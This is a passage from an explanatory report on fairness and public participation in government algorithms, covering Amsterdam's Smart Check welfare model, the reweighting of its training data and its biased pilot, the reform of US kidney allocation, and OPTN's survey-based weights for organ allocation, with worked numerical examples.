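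The results also depend on investigators' subjective labels. Suppose investigators had been wrong about 30 of the 353 non-Dutch applicants whom the model seemed to have flagged correctly. Then 207 of the 530 non-Dutch applicants flagged would be false positives, a false discovery rate of 39%. The groups would then show almost no difference in false discovery rate, the only measure on which the model looked worse for Dutch applicants.

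### Why the criteria conflict

The criteria conflict because the share of people who need investigating, called the base rate, differs between the groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained the problem using COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had called COMPAS biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. The company behind COMPAS replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

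Both claims could be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants. When base rates differ, a tool whose labels are equally reliable for both groups will wrongly flag one group more often, miss more cases in one group, or both.

Let b be a group's base rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of people needing investigation whom the model flags. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who need investigation. PPV equals 1 minus the false discovery rate.

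1. In a group of N people, b × N need investigating, and the model flags b × N × TPR of them.
2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. If the model is right two times out of three, that is one false positive for every two correct flags.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by (1 − b) × N, the number of people who do not need investigating, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

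FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose the city rebuilt Smart Check so that, in both groups, it flagged half the applications that needed investigation and two-thirds of its flags were correct. With base rates of 47% and 60%, the false positive rate would be about 22% for Dutch applicants and 37.5% for non-Dutch applicants. To make those rates equal, the city would have to accept a model that missed a larger share of cases in one group or whose flags were less reliable for one group. All three measures could be equal across the groups only if the base rates were the same or the model never flagged anyone wrongly.

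Chouldechova's result rules out perfect equality on all the criteria at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further and compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. But a better model can still narrow every gap. Suppose a new version flagged 340 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 120 of them wrongly, and 440 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 140 of them wrongly.

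| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | Invented better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 12.1 |

The new version would need to predict better for Dutch applicants, finding 220 cases instead of 209 while producing fewer false positives. More relevant data might make that possible. The whack-a-mole comparison fits better if the city keeps the same model and raises the cut-off for non-Dutch applicants. The model would then flag only the highest-scoring non-Dutch applicants, so their false discovery rate would probably fall even further below the Dutch rate while the other gaps narrowed.

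### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalize the false positive share. According to Lighthouse Reports, officials considered the harm that a needless investigation does and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it was too narrowly tied to the model's efficiency and reflected too little of its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

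The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to investigate the people the model flags. Calculating the false positive rate requires knowing how many of the people it doesn't flag had nothing wrong with their applications.

But equal false positive shares do not protect all blameless applicants equally. Suppose the city had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, or 140 people per 1,000. By the published figures, 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants did not need investigating, compared with 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. A Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would therefore have had a 26% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one a 35% chance. The city would have met its own standard, but the non-Dutch applicant could reasonably call the result unfair.

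The city described its general method in *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for people who build its models. The builders first consider which groups a model might harm and how, then use a decision chart called the Fairness tree to pick a suitable definition of fairness. The handbook says that fairness always depends on context, and that finding bias takes "effort from a wide range of stakeholders".

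Benefit recipients seem to have had no part in choosing the definition of fairness. The City of Amsterdam's account of the consultation does not mention asking the Participation Council which kind of equality mattered most to its members. The council also gave its advice in March 2022, two months before the test that, according to the Pulitzer Center, revealed heavy bias against migrants and men.

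None of the four criteria would have addressed the council's objection to using age. The criteria compare how often a model flags or wrongly flags each group, but the council objected to treating age as a reason for suspicion at all. The handbook calls this problem "procedural harm", which arises when a model relies on a characteristic that should be irrelevant, even if doing so improves its predictions.

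### Reweighting the training data

In the May 2022 test, the original model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could correct the bias, so they changed how much each past investigation counted in training.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the records cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found 40 of the Western applications and 60 of the non-Western ones investigation-worthy. A model trained on these records can learn to associate investigation-worthiness with anything that is more common among non-Western applicants, such as a particular housing situation. The team could instead use these weights:

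| Type of record | Number | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted records, half of each group is investigation-worthy, so features that reveal nationality are less useful to the model. Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions.

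The method nearly equalized the false positive share, the city's chosen measure, between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

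The improvement came with a substantially larger gap in false discovery rates, which the city was not trying to equalize. The city also did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained.

Lighthouse Reports also found that the original model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and that reweighting widened the gap. After the journalists published their findings, a city spokesperson said the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

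This omission came from an earlier choice about which groups to compare. The handbook lists 20 protected characteristics, including nationality, pregnancy and civil status, but not parenthood. Amsterdam had reason to consider parents, because its old Fraud Scorecard had treated parenthood as a risk factor. The Participation Council might also have suggested them, since one of its longtime members had helped found a group for women on welfare. An agency can ask recipients which groups to check without first teaching them any formulas.

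### What changed in the pilot

When the city used the reweighted model on live applications in 2023, both earlier biases reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22% more often than men. The reweighting had corrected a pattern in old investigations, and it could have overcorrected if that pattern was weaker among new applicants. The published accounts do not establish whether this happened, and it would not easily explain the reversal for gender, which the team had not tried to correct.

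The alderman spoke of "enormous bias", but the City of Amsterdam reported that its evaluators could not determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if few people were wrongly flagged. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied during the pilot and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it wrongly flagged about 98 women, and a difference of 18 people could plausibly be chance. But the city has promised to rule out discrimination, and an inconclusive test doesn't do that.

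The cut-off of 0.56 may also have been too low, as Lighthouse Reports suspects. As a rough calculation, if half the training cases were worth investigating, a score of 0.56 meant slightly better than even odds among cases like those. Among ordinary applicants, of whom perhaps 7% need investigating, the same score would mean only about a 9% chance that the applicant did. To flag only people with a real probability above 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

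This calculation assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training cases and that the share caseworkers flagged approximates the share that needed investigating. Still, the difference matters because a true cut-off of 56% implies that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed case, while a cut-off of 9% implies that a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The city wanted fewer needless investigations, so it is unlikely that anyone chose the second ratio deliberately.

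Amsterdam was unusually open with the journalists. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes how few independent evaluations of working government systems exist. The Amsterdam evidence still has gaps. The city could not exactly reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report, though they led to the same conclusions. The city shared totals for only one characteristic at a time, so they cannot be used to test Hans de Zwart's warning about bias against migrant women.

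### Asking people to choose the criteria

People without AI training can make these choices if someone explains them. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 such people to assess a model that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. The model used a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records with 20 features, of which only age and gender were legally protected.

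Each participant sat with a researcher and used an interactive program to make three decisions while thinking aloud. They chose and ranked the features on which the model should treat people fairly, matched each feature with a fairness criterion, and set the largest gap between groups that they would accept. Luo and colleagues report that most earlier studies of people's fairness preferences hid the mathematics from participants, which made the task easier but left researchers to translate the answers into criteria.

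The participants wanted to check for fairness on many features that the law does not protect. They also chose different criteria for different features, and some preferred to design their own criteria. In the child welfare interviews by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, each person gave the same answer about equalized odds for every characteristic. Those participants had only three criteria to consider, which may explain some of the difference. The studies also covered different subjects, and a person may reasonably want one kind of equality from a bank and another from a child welfare agency.

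These studies are small, and the participants' answers did not affect anyone's loan. Luo and colleagues also worked with people individually, so their study does not show how participants with conflicting preferences would settle on one rule. A city would need a way to do that, such as a vote or a discussion that ends in a joint recommendation.

The participants' limits on acceptable gaps varied but were stricter than those experts usually apply. One common expert rule allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points between groups. Another requires the worse-off group to get the good outcome at least 80% as often as the other group. The original Smart Check model would have failed the second rule, because it left 47% of non-Dutch applicants unflagged compared with 65% of Dutch ones, a ratio of 72%. But the gap in false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose, was only 4 points in the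 published figures, so the city would have had no reason to reweight the data under the 10-point rule.

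## How patients and the public changed the goal of US kidney allocation

Kidney patients in the United States joined a long public argument about the algorithm that ranks people for kidneys from dead donors, and helped change its objective. This algorithm was in real use, unlike the model that people judged in the loan study. In 2007, the experts in charge proposed getting as many years of life as possible from the available kidneys. The rule that took effect in 2014 applies a version of that goal only to the best fifth of kidneys.

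### How the ranking worked before 2014

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 requires the federal health department to hire an outside body to run the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). Throughout the reform, that body was the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit. Federal regulations from 2000 require OPTN's rules to be equitable and to "seek to achieve the best use of donated organs". The Act also requires OPTN to let the public comment on its criteria. The rules are therefore a government algorithm, although a private organization writes them and runs the software.

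When a kidney becomes available, the software removes incompatible patients, such as those with the wrong blood type, and ranks the rest. It produces a new ranking for every donor, according to the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022).

Before 2014, a patient's rank depended mainly on time spent on the waiting list. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) traces this to a gradual change in the rules, which at first favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. As anti-rejection drugs improved, OPTN gave less credit for matching, which left waiting time as the main factor.

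Allocating kidneys by waiting time did not consider how long a kidney would work or how long its recipient would live. According to OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), kidneys likely to work for many years often went to people who had few years to live. Using waiting time also favoured patients with good medical care, because it began when a doctor put them on the list. The transplant physician Jerry McCauley, in *Having a Heart (Or a Kidney)*, recalls that African Americans waited twice as long as White patients at the time. At a 2002 conference, he said the system conflicted with the Civil Rights Act. OPTN's board ordered a full review the next year.

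### Life years from transplant

OPTN's kidney committee first proposed ranking patients by "life years from transplant", or LYFT. This is how long a patient can expect to live with a transplant minus how long they can expect to live on dialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys have failed. Each year on dialysis, including any after a transplanted kidney fails, counts as 0.8 of a year because patients report a lower quality of life on it.

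Two invented patients show who gains.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years with a working transplant | 15 | 9 |
| Years on dialysis after it fails | 12 | 1 |
| Years on dialysis without a transplant | 15 | 5 |
| LYFT | 15 + (0.8 × 12) − (0.8 × 15) = 12.6 | 9 + (0.8 × 1) − (0.8 × 5) = 5.8 |

The transplant would double the older patient's remaining life, from 5 years to 10, and the older patient would die much sooner without it. The younger patient still ranks first because LYFT counts the years gained, and 30-year-olds usually gain more.

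### The forum in Dallas

OPTN presented this plan at a public forum in a Dallas airport hotel in February 2007. The scholar David Robinson tells the story in his book *Voices in the Code*, which draws on interviews and unpublished archives, according to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation. He also described the forum at a panel discussion, and Hendrix (2023) published a transcript of it under the same title as the book.

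Hundreds of people came, including surgeons, nurses, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors. Analysts showed them a chart of who would gain and who would lose. The share of kidneys going to people in their 20s would rise from 7% to 23%, while people in their 50s would lose about half their share.

The lunchtime speaker was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles with an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He ran marathons and had looked after himself for decades, but he was now close to needing dialysis. He argued that the plan would punish him for having kept his kidneys working so long, since he would have ranked near the top if they had failed when he was 30.

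Patients also told the committee that they wanted a way to move up the list over time. Some people warned that patients with low scores might lose hope and even stop dialysis. The committee accepted that allocating most kidneys by LYFT did not balance medical benefit with fairness. In 2008 it published a version that combined LYFT with years on dialysis, with LYFT's weight ranging from 80% for the best kidneys to zero for the worst.

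Suppose the invented 30-year-old has been on dialysis for one year and the 60-year-old for six.

| Kidney | Score at age 30 | Score at age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The very best | (0.8 × 12.6) + (0.2 × 1) = 10.3 | (0.8 × 5.8) + (0.2 × 6) = 5.8 |
| Worse than 90% of kidneys | (0.08 × 12.6) + (0.92 × 1) = 1.9 | (0.08 × 5.8) + (0.92 × 6) = 6.0 |

The older patient now comes first for the poorer kidney. But the older patient would need about 27 more years of dialysis than the younger one to rank equally for the best kidney, if their LYFT scores stayed the same, and can expect to survive only five years on dialysis. The concession helped older patients move up, mostly for kidneys that would not last as long.

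OPTN also published simulations of the 2008 version. The share of kidneys going to people aged 50 to 64 would fall from 37.8% to 29.5%, and the share going to African Americans would rise from 32.5% to 37.7%. One likely reason for the rise is that this version gave credit for years on dialysis before a patient joined the list. Robinson told the panel that maximizing benefit would have favoured wealthier and whiter patients. That may have been true of the 2007 plan, but the 2008 forecast contradicts it on race.

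After another forum, in St. Louis in January 2009, the committee abandoned LYFT. OPTN attributes this to LYFT's complexity. It used too many variables, and a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals could not tell whose medical tests to keep up to date. Robinson attributes the decision more to objections like Grawe's. Concerns about fairness clearly drove the changes between 2007 and 2008, but the hospitals' practical complaints seem to have mattered at least as much to the final decision.

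### Age matching and the law

The committee's next plan, published in February 2011, was simpler. The best 20% of kidneys would go first to the patients likely to live longest, and the rest would go first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Robinson describes the aim as keeping everyone's chances roughly as they were while changing which kidney each person got. But American Medical News (2011) printed the official forecast, in which the share of kidneys going to people aged 65 and over fell from 16% to 11%.

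That August, the committee heard that age matching might break the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the objection came from the government. The committee consulted legal experts and dropped the idea.

### The rule adopted in 2014

The committee kept the part of the plan for the best kidneys. That part ranks kidneys by how long they are likely to work and adult patients by how long they are likely to live after a transplant. The top 20% of patients get priority for the top 20% of kidneys, after some smaller groups such as children and people whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney. For the other kidneys, waiting time is still the main factor, but it now counts from when a patient begins dialysis, even if a doctor adds them to the list years later.

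In *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013), the committee's chair, John Friedewald, showed the board what each option would have achieved.

| Option | Life years gained per year of transplants | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus priority for the top 20% | 15,223 | 46% |
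| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Priority for the top 20% (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

Choosing the last option over LYFT meant giving up about 17,400 life years annually to keep 23% of the kidneys going to people over 50. Whether that was worth it could not be calculated, but anyone who read the table could form an opinion.

The 8,380 life years in the table include all the time people live after a transplant. That total rises whenever kidneys go to younger people, who would also have lived longer on dialysis. OPTN also estimated how much longer people live with a transplant than if they had stayed on the waiting list, which would rise from 5.01 to 5.27 years per transplant. Multiplying each figure by the number of transplants in its simulation gives a total gain of only about 2,100 years.

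The adopted rule also depends on age more than its description suggests. The survival score is based on age, diabetes, time on dialysis and any earlier transplant. Friedewald reported that 97% of patients aged 18 to 25 were in the top 20%, compared with 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and none of the 45,747 aged 56 or older. The results differed this much by age even though the law had stopped the committee from using a 15-year age band. Diabetes counts against a 40-year-old who has not started dialysis as much as being 15 years older would.

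OPTN's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Kidney Allocation Public Comment Proposal* (2012) told the public that age would not affect priority for most candidates. This fairly describes the other 80% of kidneys. But the document also reported that more than 60% of kidneys then went to people aged 50 and over, so the forecast of 52% suggests that even this compromise would reduce their share.

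The public could comment on the full proposal from September to December 2012. Sixteen comments dealt with the survival score, and some objected to its use of age or doubted its accuracy, but the committee left the score unchanged. Eight comments opposed giving patients credit for time on dialysis before they joined the waiting list. The committee rejected them because limiting that credit would disproportionately harm minority patients. The committee changed some details, such as when a patient must give special consent to a lower-quality kidney. By then, the public had far less influence over the objective than in 2007.

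The new system took effect on 4 December 2014, more than a decade after the review began. OPTN says hundreds of people took part, including patients, living donors and donors' families. The committee considered over 50 simulations and asked for written comments in 2008, 2011 and 2012.

### Results for different groups

Robinson showed the panel that transplant rates for patients of different races on the waiting list moved closer together after 2014. He attributes this to the new starting date for waiting time, a change unrelated to maximizing life years.

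The National Academies reported that Black patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys still had less access to transplants than similar White patients, although Hispanic patients had about the same access as White patients. People in rural areas were also less likely to get a kidney. Few people with diabetes qualify for the priority given to the top 20%, and because diabetes is common among Black and Hispanic patients, these groups may benefit less from it.

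*Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* (2019) suggests that middle-aged recipients may have suffered a disproportionate share of the extra deaths after the new allocation rules took effect. The rules gave more kidneys to people who had been on dialysis for a long time or were hard to match, and these patients face higher risks. Worse average survival could therefore be partly a consequence of fairer access.

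The share of kidney candidates aged 55 or older, who have no chance at the top tier, also rose from 33% in 1999 to 55% in 2021, according to *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* (2025).

The economists Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini have since estimated that transplants under the system they studied added an average of 8.8 years of life, according to NBER's summary of their work, *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved*. A lottery would add 7.9 years, and a system designed only to maximize life years could add up to 13.8. That system would send kidneys to relatively healthy patients and leave sicker ones without.

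### Why participation made a difference

Robinson judges participation by comparing what the experts wanted at the start with what they got. They wanted to maximize life years, and he says many of them are still angry that the system doesn't. By contrast, neither Allegheny County's meetings nor Amsterdam's Participation Council is known to have changed what a model predicts.

He gives several reasons for the difference:

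- **Published forecasts.** People could see who would gain and lose before anyone adopted a rule. A separate organization, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, ran the simulations and still publishes regular reports on how the system performs.
- **A shared vocabulary.** Staff wrote plain-language summaries and drew charts, so a traffic engineer could argue with a surgeon about the same numbers. Robinson once thought that releasing the data would be enough. He now thinks somebody has to pay for the explaining.
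- **Repeated rounds.** Robinson began by thinking of public opinion as something officials could collect, like coal. He found instead that people influenced one another over the years and changed their minds about what was fair.

He also credits the data scientists, who in some important cases said that a seemingly technical choice was a moral one that a wider group should make.

Weimer and Wilk (2019) reach a similar view in *Allocation of Indivisible Life-Saving Goods With Both Intrinsic and Relational Quality*. They call the process "stakeholder rulemaking" and argue that it can combine evidence with values. But kidney allocation had unusual advantages, including a legal duty to take comments, decades of data and patients who already belonged to organized groups. Welfare applicants in Amsterdam had far fewer such advantages.

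### Who was missing, and what the delay cost

Professionals still dominated. Four of the seven organizations that OPTN lists at the St. Louis forum represented people who work in transplantation. Patients often got involved by luck. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a group for people with his disease, and another patient learned of the reform because his kidney doctor sat on the committee. Anyone who wanted to speak in person had to be well enough to travel and able to pay for the trip. Robinson does not recommend this kind of outreach as a model. He also told the panel about an email in which the head of UNOS compared public participation to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall.

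The process was slow, and patients were dying while it went on. According to *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update* (Friedewald, 2011), the committee had simulated priority for the top 20% by November 2009. It then spent about two years on age matching before returning to the earlier idea, which took effect five years after the simulation. At 8,380 life years annually, patients lost about 42,000 years of life after transplant because of the delay, or about 10,600 by the narrower measure. Consultation does not explain all of the delay, since the last 18 months came after the board meeting in June 2013.

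The debate also focused on what the formula could change, and Robinson found that the documents scarcely mention geography. Yet a patient's chances depended heavily on where they lived, because most kidneys went first to people in the donor's local area. Stanford HAI reports that waiting times were up to 20 times longer in some areas than in others. In 2017, Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, sued over the boundaries. The case moved within days, and OPTN later redrew its maps for other organs too. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* describes how OPTN replaced the old kidney areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles in 2021.

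The people with the most to gain may have been those who never reached the waiting list. Some never learn that a transplant is possible. Transplant centres turn others down, perhaps because staff expect them to struggle with follow-up care and a failed transplant would hurt the centre's record. An allocation formula can't help patients who aren't on the list, and the forums mostly drew people who were already part of the transplant system. The centres' selection committees still meet without patients or their families. OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint Calls for Greater Transparency in Organ Transplant Selection Committees* (2025) summarizes a November 2025 *JAMA* article in which three doctors called for patients to have a voice in those decisions.

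## Turning public judgments into weights for organ allocation

The 2014 kidney reform ranked patients by categories, such as the top 20% of kidneys or the donor's local area. OPTN has since begun to replace these categories with a single score that adds up several goals. It asked patients, transplant professionals and the public how much each goal should count, for lungs in 2020 and for kidneys in 2022. The lung score took effect in March 2023. The kidney score is unfinished because the federal government paused the work in 2025. In May 2026, an emergency change increased the weight of distance in the lung score, which had come last among the goals in both exercises.

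### A score that adds up goals

Under the older lung rules, a patient just inside a circle around the donor's hospital could rank above a sicker patient just outside it. The new approach, which OPTN calls continuous distribution, removes these boundaries. The software rates each candidate from 0 to 1 on each goal, multiplies each rating by the goal's weight and adds up the results. A high rating on one goal can offset a low rating on another.

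OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the formulas, so anyone can work through a case. Suppose two adult candidates, A and B, differ in only three respects. Without a transplant, A can expect to live for three months of the coming year and B for six. With a transplant, A can expect to live for three of the next five years and B for three and a half. A is 850 nautical miles from the donor, and B is 40.

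| Goal | Weight | A's rating | B's rating | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 | 0.424 | 0.167 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Nearness to the donor | 10 | 0.757 | 0.999 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| Total | | | | 33.2 | 31.7 |

A comes first by 1.5 points. The other 40 points go to children, people who once donated an organ, and patients who are hard to match because of their blood type, height or antibodies.

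A candidate's score depends on the shape of each rating scale as well as the weight. Urgency and survival both have a weight of 25, but the survival scale is a straight line and the urgency scale is a curve. A candidate who can expect to lose half of the coming year gets only a sixth of the urgency points. OPTN's lung committee built the scales, and the public exercise covered only the weights. Six months after the launch, OPTN had to change the allocation rules again to improve access for patients with blood type O.

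### From comparisons to weights

Few people could say offhand that urgency deserves 25% of a score and nearness 10%, so OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare two goals at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). A calculation then turns the answers into weights.

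Suppose a participant rates urgency over survival at 3, urgency over nearness at 5 and survival over nearness at 2. The reverse of each comparison is its reciprocal, so survival over urgency is 1/3.

| | Urgency | Survival | Nearness | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | ∛15 = 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | ∛(2/3) = 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Nearness | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | ∛(1/10) = 0.46 | 0.12 |

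The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. The three means add up to 3.80, and dividing each by that total gives the weights.

These answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is three times as important as survival, and survival is twice as important as nearness, then urgency should be 3 × 2 = 6 times as important as nearness, but the participant said 5. The weights are a compromise, with urgency about 5.3 times as important as nearness. Saaty's test compares a participant's inconsistency with that of random answers. This participant's ratio is about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.1.

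If the same participant had instead rated nearness over urgency at 5, the answers would rank urgency above survival, survival above nearness, and nearness above urgency. The calculation would still produce weights of 27% for urgency, 28% for survival and 44% for nearness, and only a consistency check would reveal the contradiction.

The method also relies on assumptions that even a consistent participant may not share. It treats a rating of 3 as exactly three times as important, although somebody who chooses "moderate" may have no ratio in mind. It also assumes that everyone pictures the same range, since being near could mean 40 miles instead of 80 or 40 instead of 4,000. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports that OPTN reworded this option four days after the kidney exercise opened, telling participants to assume that the other candidate was a very long flight away.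 Participants who answered before the change saw a vaguer question.

Adding up the goals assumes that each goal's weight stays the same in all circumstances. Several kidney participants disagreed, and wanted distance to matter more for lower-quality kidneys that would suffer from a long journey. OPTN could allow for that by using different weights for different kidneys, as it did in its 2008 proposal. It would be harder to satisfy a lung participant who wanted the sickest patient to come first only if the candidates' chances of survival were equal, because no ordinary set of weights can implement that rule.

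Averaging can also hide disagreement. If one person rates urgency over survival at 9 and another rates survival over urgency at 9, the geometric mean is 1, as if both thought the goals equally important. Alcorn (2020) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that patients and hospital professionals gave extreme answers in both directions on this question, but the averages leaned only moderately either way.

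### What 196 people said about lungs

OPTN ran the lung exercise from August to early October 2020, on its website and through 11 regional meetings and nine committee meetings. Of the 196 people who took part, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients or recipients' relatives. Alcorn credits outreach for the latter group's share, which was larger than in OPTN's usual public comments. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on 16 comparisons, or about 30 seconds each.

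The score that OPTN then used for lungs gave urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant. All six groups of participants wanted survival to count for more than that. Hospital professionals were closest to the existing balance, with 56% for urgency and 44% for survival, while the general public nearly reversed it, with 36% for urgency and 64% for survival.

The groups disagreed about other goals too. Hospital professionals were the only group to rank urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organizations, which recover donated organs and offer them to hospitals, gave first place to people who had once donated an organ. Every other group put past donors last or second to last.

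Some participants objected that the question about survival covered only the first year after a transplant. One thought a year was too short, and another would have voted differently if asked about longer-term outcomes. The score that OPTN adopted measures survival over five years, so its weight for survival applies to an outcome participants had not rated.

### The kidney exercise and how to count its participants

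For kidneys, OPTN described types of patient instead of abstract goals. From January to March 2022, 431 people compared eight types. Their combined answers to the 28 comparisons form a single order:

1. A patient who can no longer have dialysis and will die without a transplant
2. A patient who is extremely hard to match
3. A child or a past living donor, with opinion split between them
4. A patient likely to live long enough to make full use of a long-lasting kidney
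5. A patient who has waited 10 to 15 years
6. A patient whose kidneys have failed after a liver transplant
7. A patient very near the donor's hospital

A highly ranked goal may affect few patients. One participant who put the top-ranked type of patient ahead of someone with a long wait also noted that such cases are rare. The goals ranked fourth and fifth affect many more people. Participants preferred a patient with a long life expectancy to one who had waited over a decade, whereas waiting time has been the main factor in allocating most kidneys since 2014.

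But most of these participants work in transplantation. Hospital professionals made up 65% of the total, patients 10%, and the general public and others 1%. Both exercises therefore reported a second set of results, in which each of six groups counted equally.

| Group | Influence if each person counts equally | Influence if each group counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% | 17% |
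| Three other groups of professionals | 25% | 50% |
| Patients | 10% | 17% |
| General public and others | 1% | 17% |

Suppose hospital professionals would give urgency 40% of the score and every other group would give it 20%. Counting each person equally produces a weight of 33%, while counting each group equally produces 23%. The lung exercise suggests that counting groups equally does lower the weight on urgency, because urgency ranked only third under that method.

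The second method gives about four members of the public as much influence as 280 hospital professionals, so one unusual answer from the public could change the result. Professionals still have two-thirds of the influence because they make up four of the six groups. Larkin labels these results "population-adjusted", but the weighting doesn't match the make-up of any population.

Alcorn and Larkin both warn the committees that the exercise is "not a public opinion survey". They also note that the raw results lean towards hospital professionals, and they tell the committees to read participants' comments together with the ratings. The participants volunteered, often through transplant meetings, so their answers can't represent those of all patients or the country.

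### The weights OPTN adopted

The old lung policy had no explicit weights, so OPTN hired RTI International, a research firm, to estimate the weights its categories implied. RTI analysed records of past rankings and estimated the weights that would approximately reproduce them. The table compares these estimates with the weights from the survey, the lung committee's own answers to the exercise and the score that took effect in 2023.

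| Goal | Old policy (estimate) | Survey, groups counted equally | Lung committee, 2020 | Adopted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Hard-to-match patients | 5% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Age (under 18) | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Past living donors | – | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Nearness to the donor | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

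The committee's figures add up to only 91%. Alcorn reports elsewhere that the committee gave 54% to fairness goals, which would fit if the figure for hard-to-match patients should be 19%. The old policy's 4% for age also put adults ahead of children when the donor was an adult.

The 81% comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a transplant in practice. If the 81 points were spread evenly over that distance, a candidate would lose only about nine points for an extra 500 miles. Over more realistic distances, the analysts found that nearness still mattered more than any other factor, but by a much smaller margin than the 81% suggests.

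The balance between urgency and survival is the clearest sign that the survey may have influenced the adopted score. The committee's own answers favoured urgency by almost three to one, but the adopted score weights the two about equally, as survey participants wanted. However, the committee had other evidence by then, and the switch from one-year to five-year survival could also explain the higher weight on survival. The survey had less effect on the weight for past living donors, which was less than half of what participants gave.

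### Testing the weights before adopting them

The committee planned to compare the survey results with its own priorities, the old policy's implied weights and the legal requirements, and then choose several sets of weights to simulate. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which had also simulated the kidney proposals, runs the simulations by replaying records of donors and patients under each set of weights. It estimates how many patients would die waiting, who would get transplants and how far the organs would travel.

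Simulating every possible combination would take too long. The lung committee therefore also worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who used multi-objective optimization. This technique searches for sets of weights that can't be improved on one outcome without making another worse. In an invented example, four sets of weights might give these results:

| Weights | Deaths on the waiting list per year | Median distance organs travel |
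|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 200 | 150 miles |
| Set 2 | 180 | 250 miles |
| Set 3 | 185 | 300 miles |
| Set 4 | 176 | 500 miles |

The committee can discard set 3, because set 2 results in fewer deaths and less travel. The choice among the other sets can't be settled by mathematics alone, because fewer deaths come with more travel. Moving from set 1 to set 2 prevents 20 deaths but adds 100 miles, while moving from set 2 to set 4 prevents only four more deaths and adds another 250 miles.

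This is a better question for the public than whether survival is "moderately" more important than nearness, because people can see what their answer would do. OPTN asked its survey questions before it ran the simulations, whereas patients at the 2007 Dallas forum saw who would gain and lose before they gave their views.

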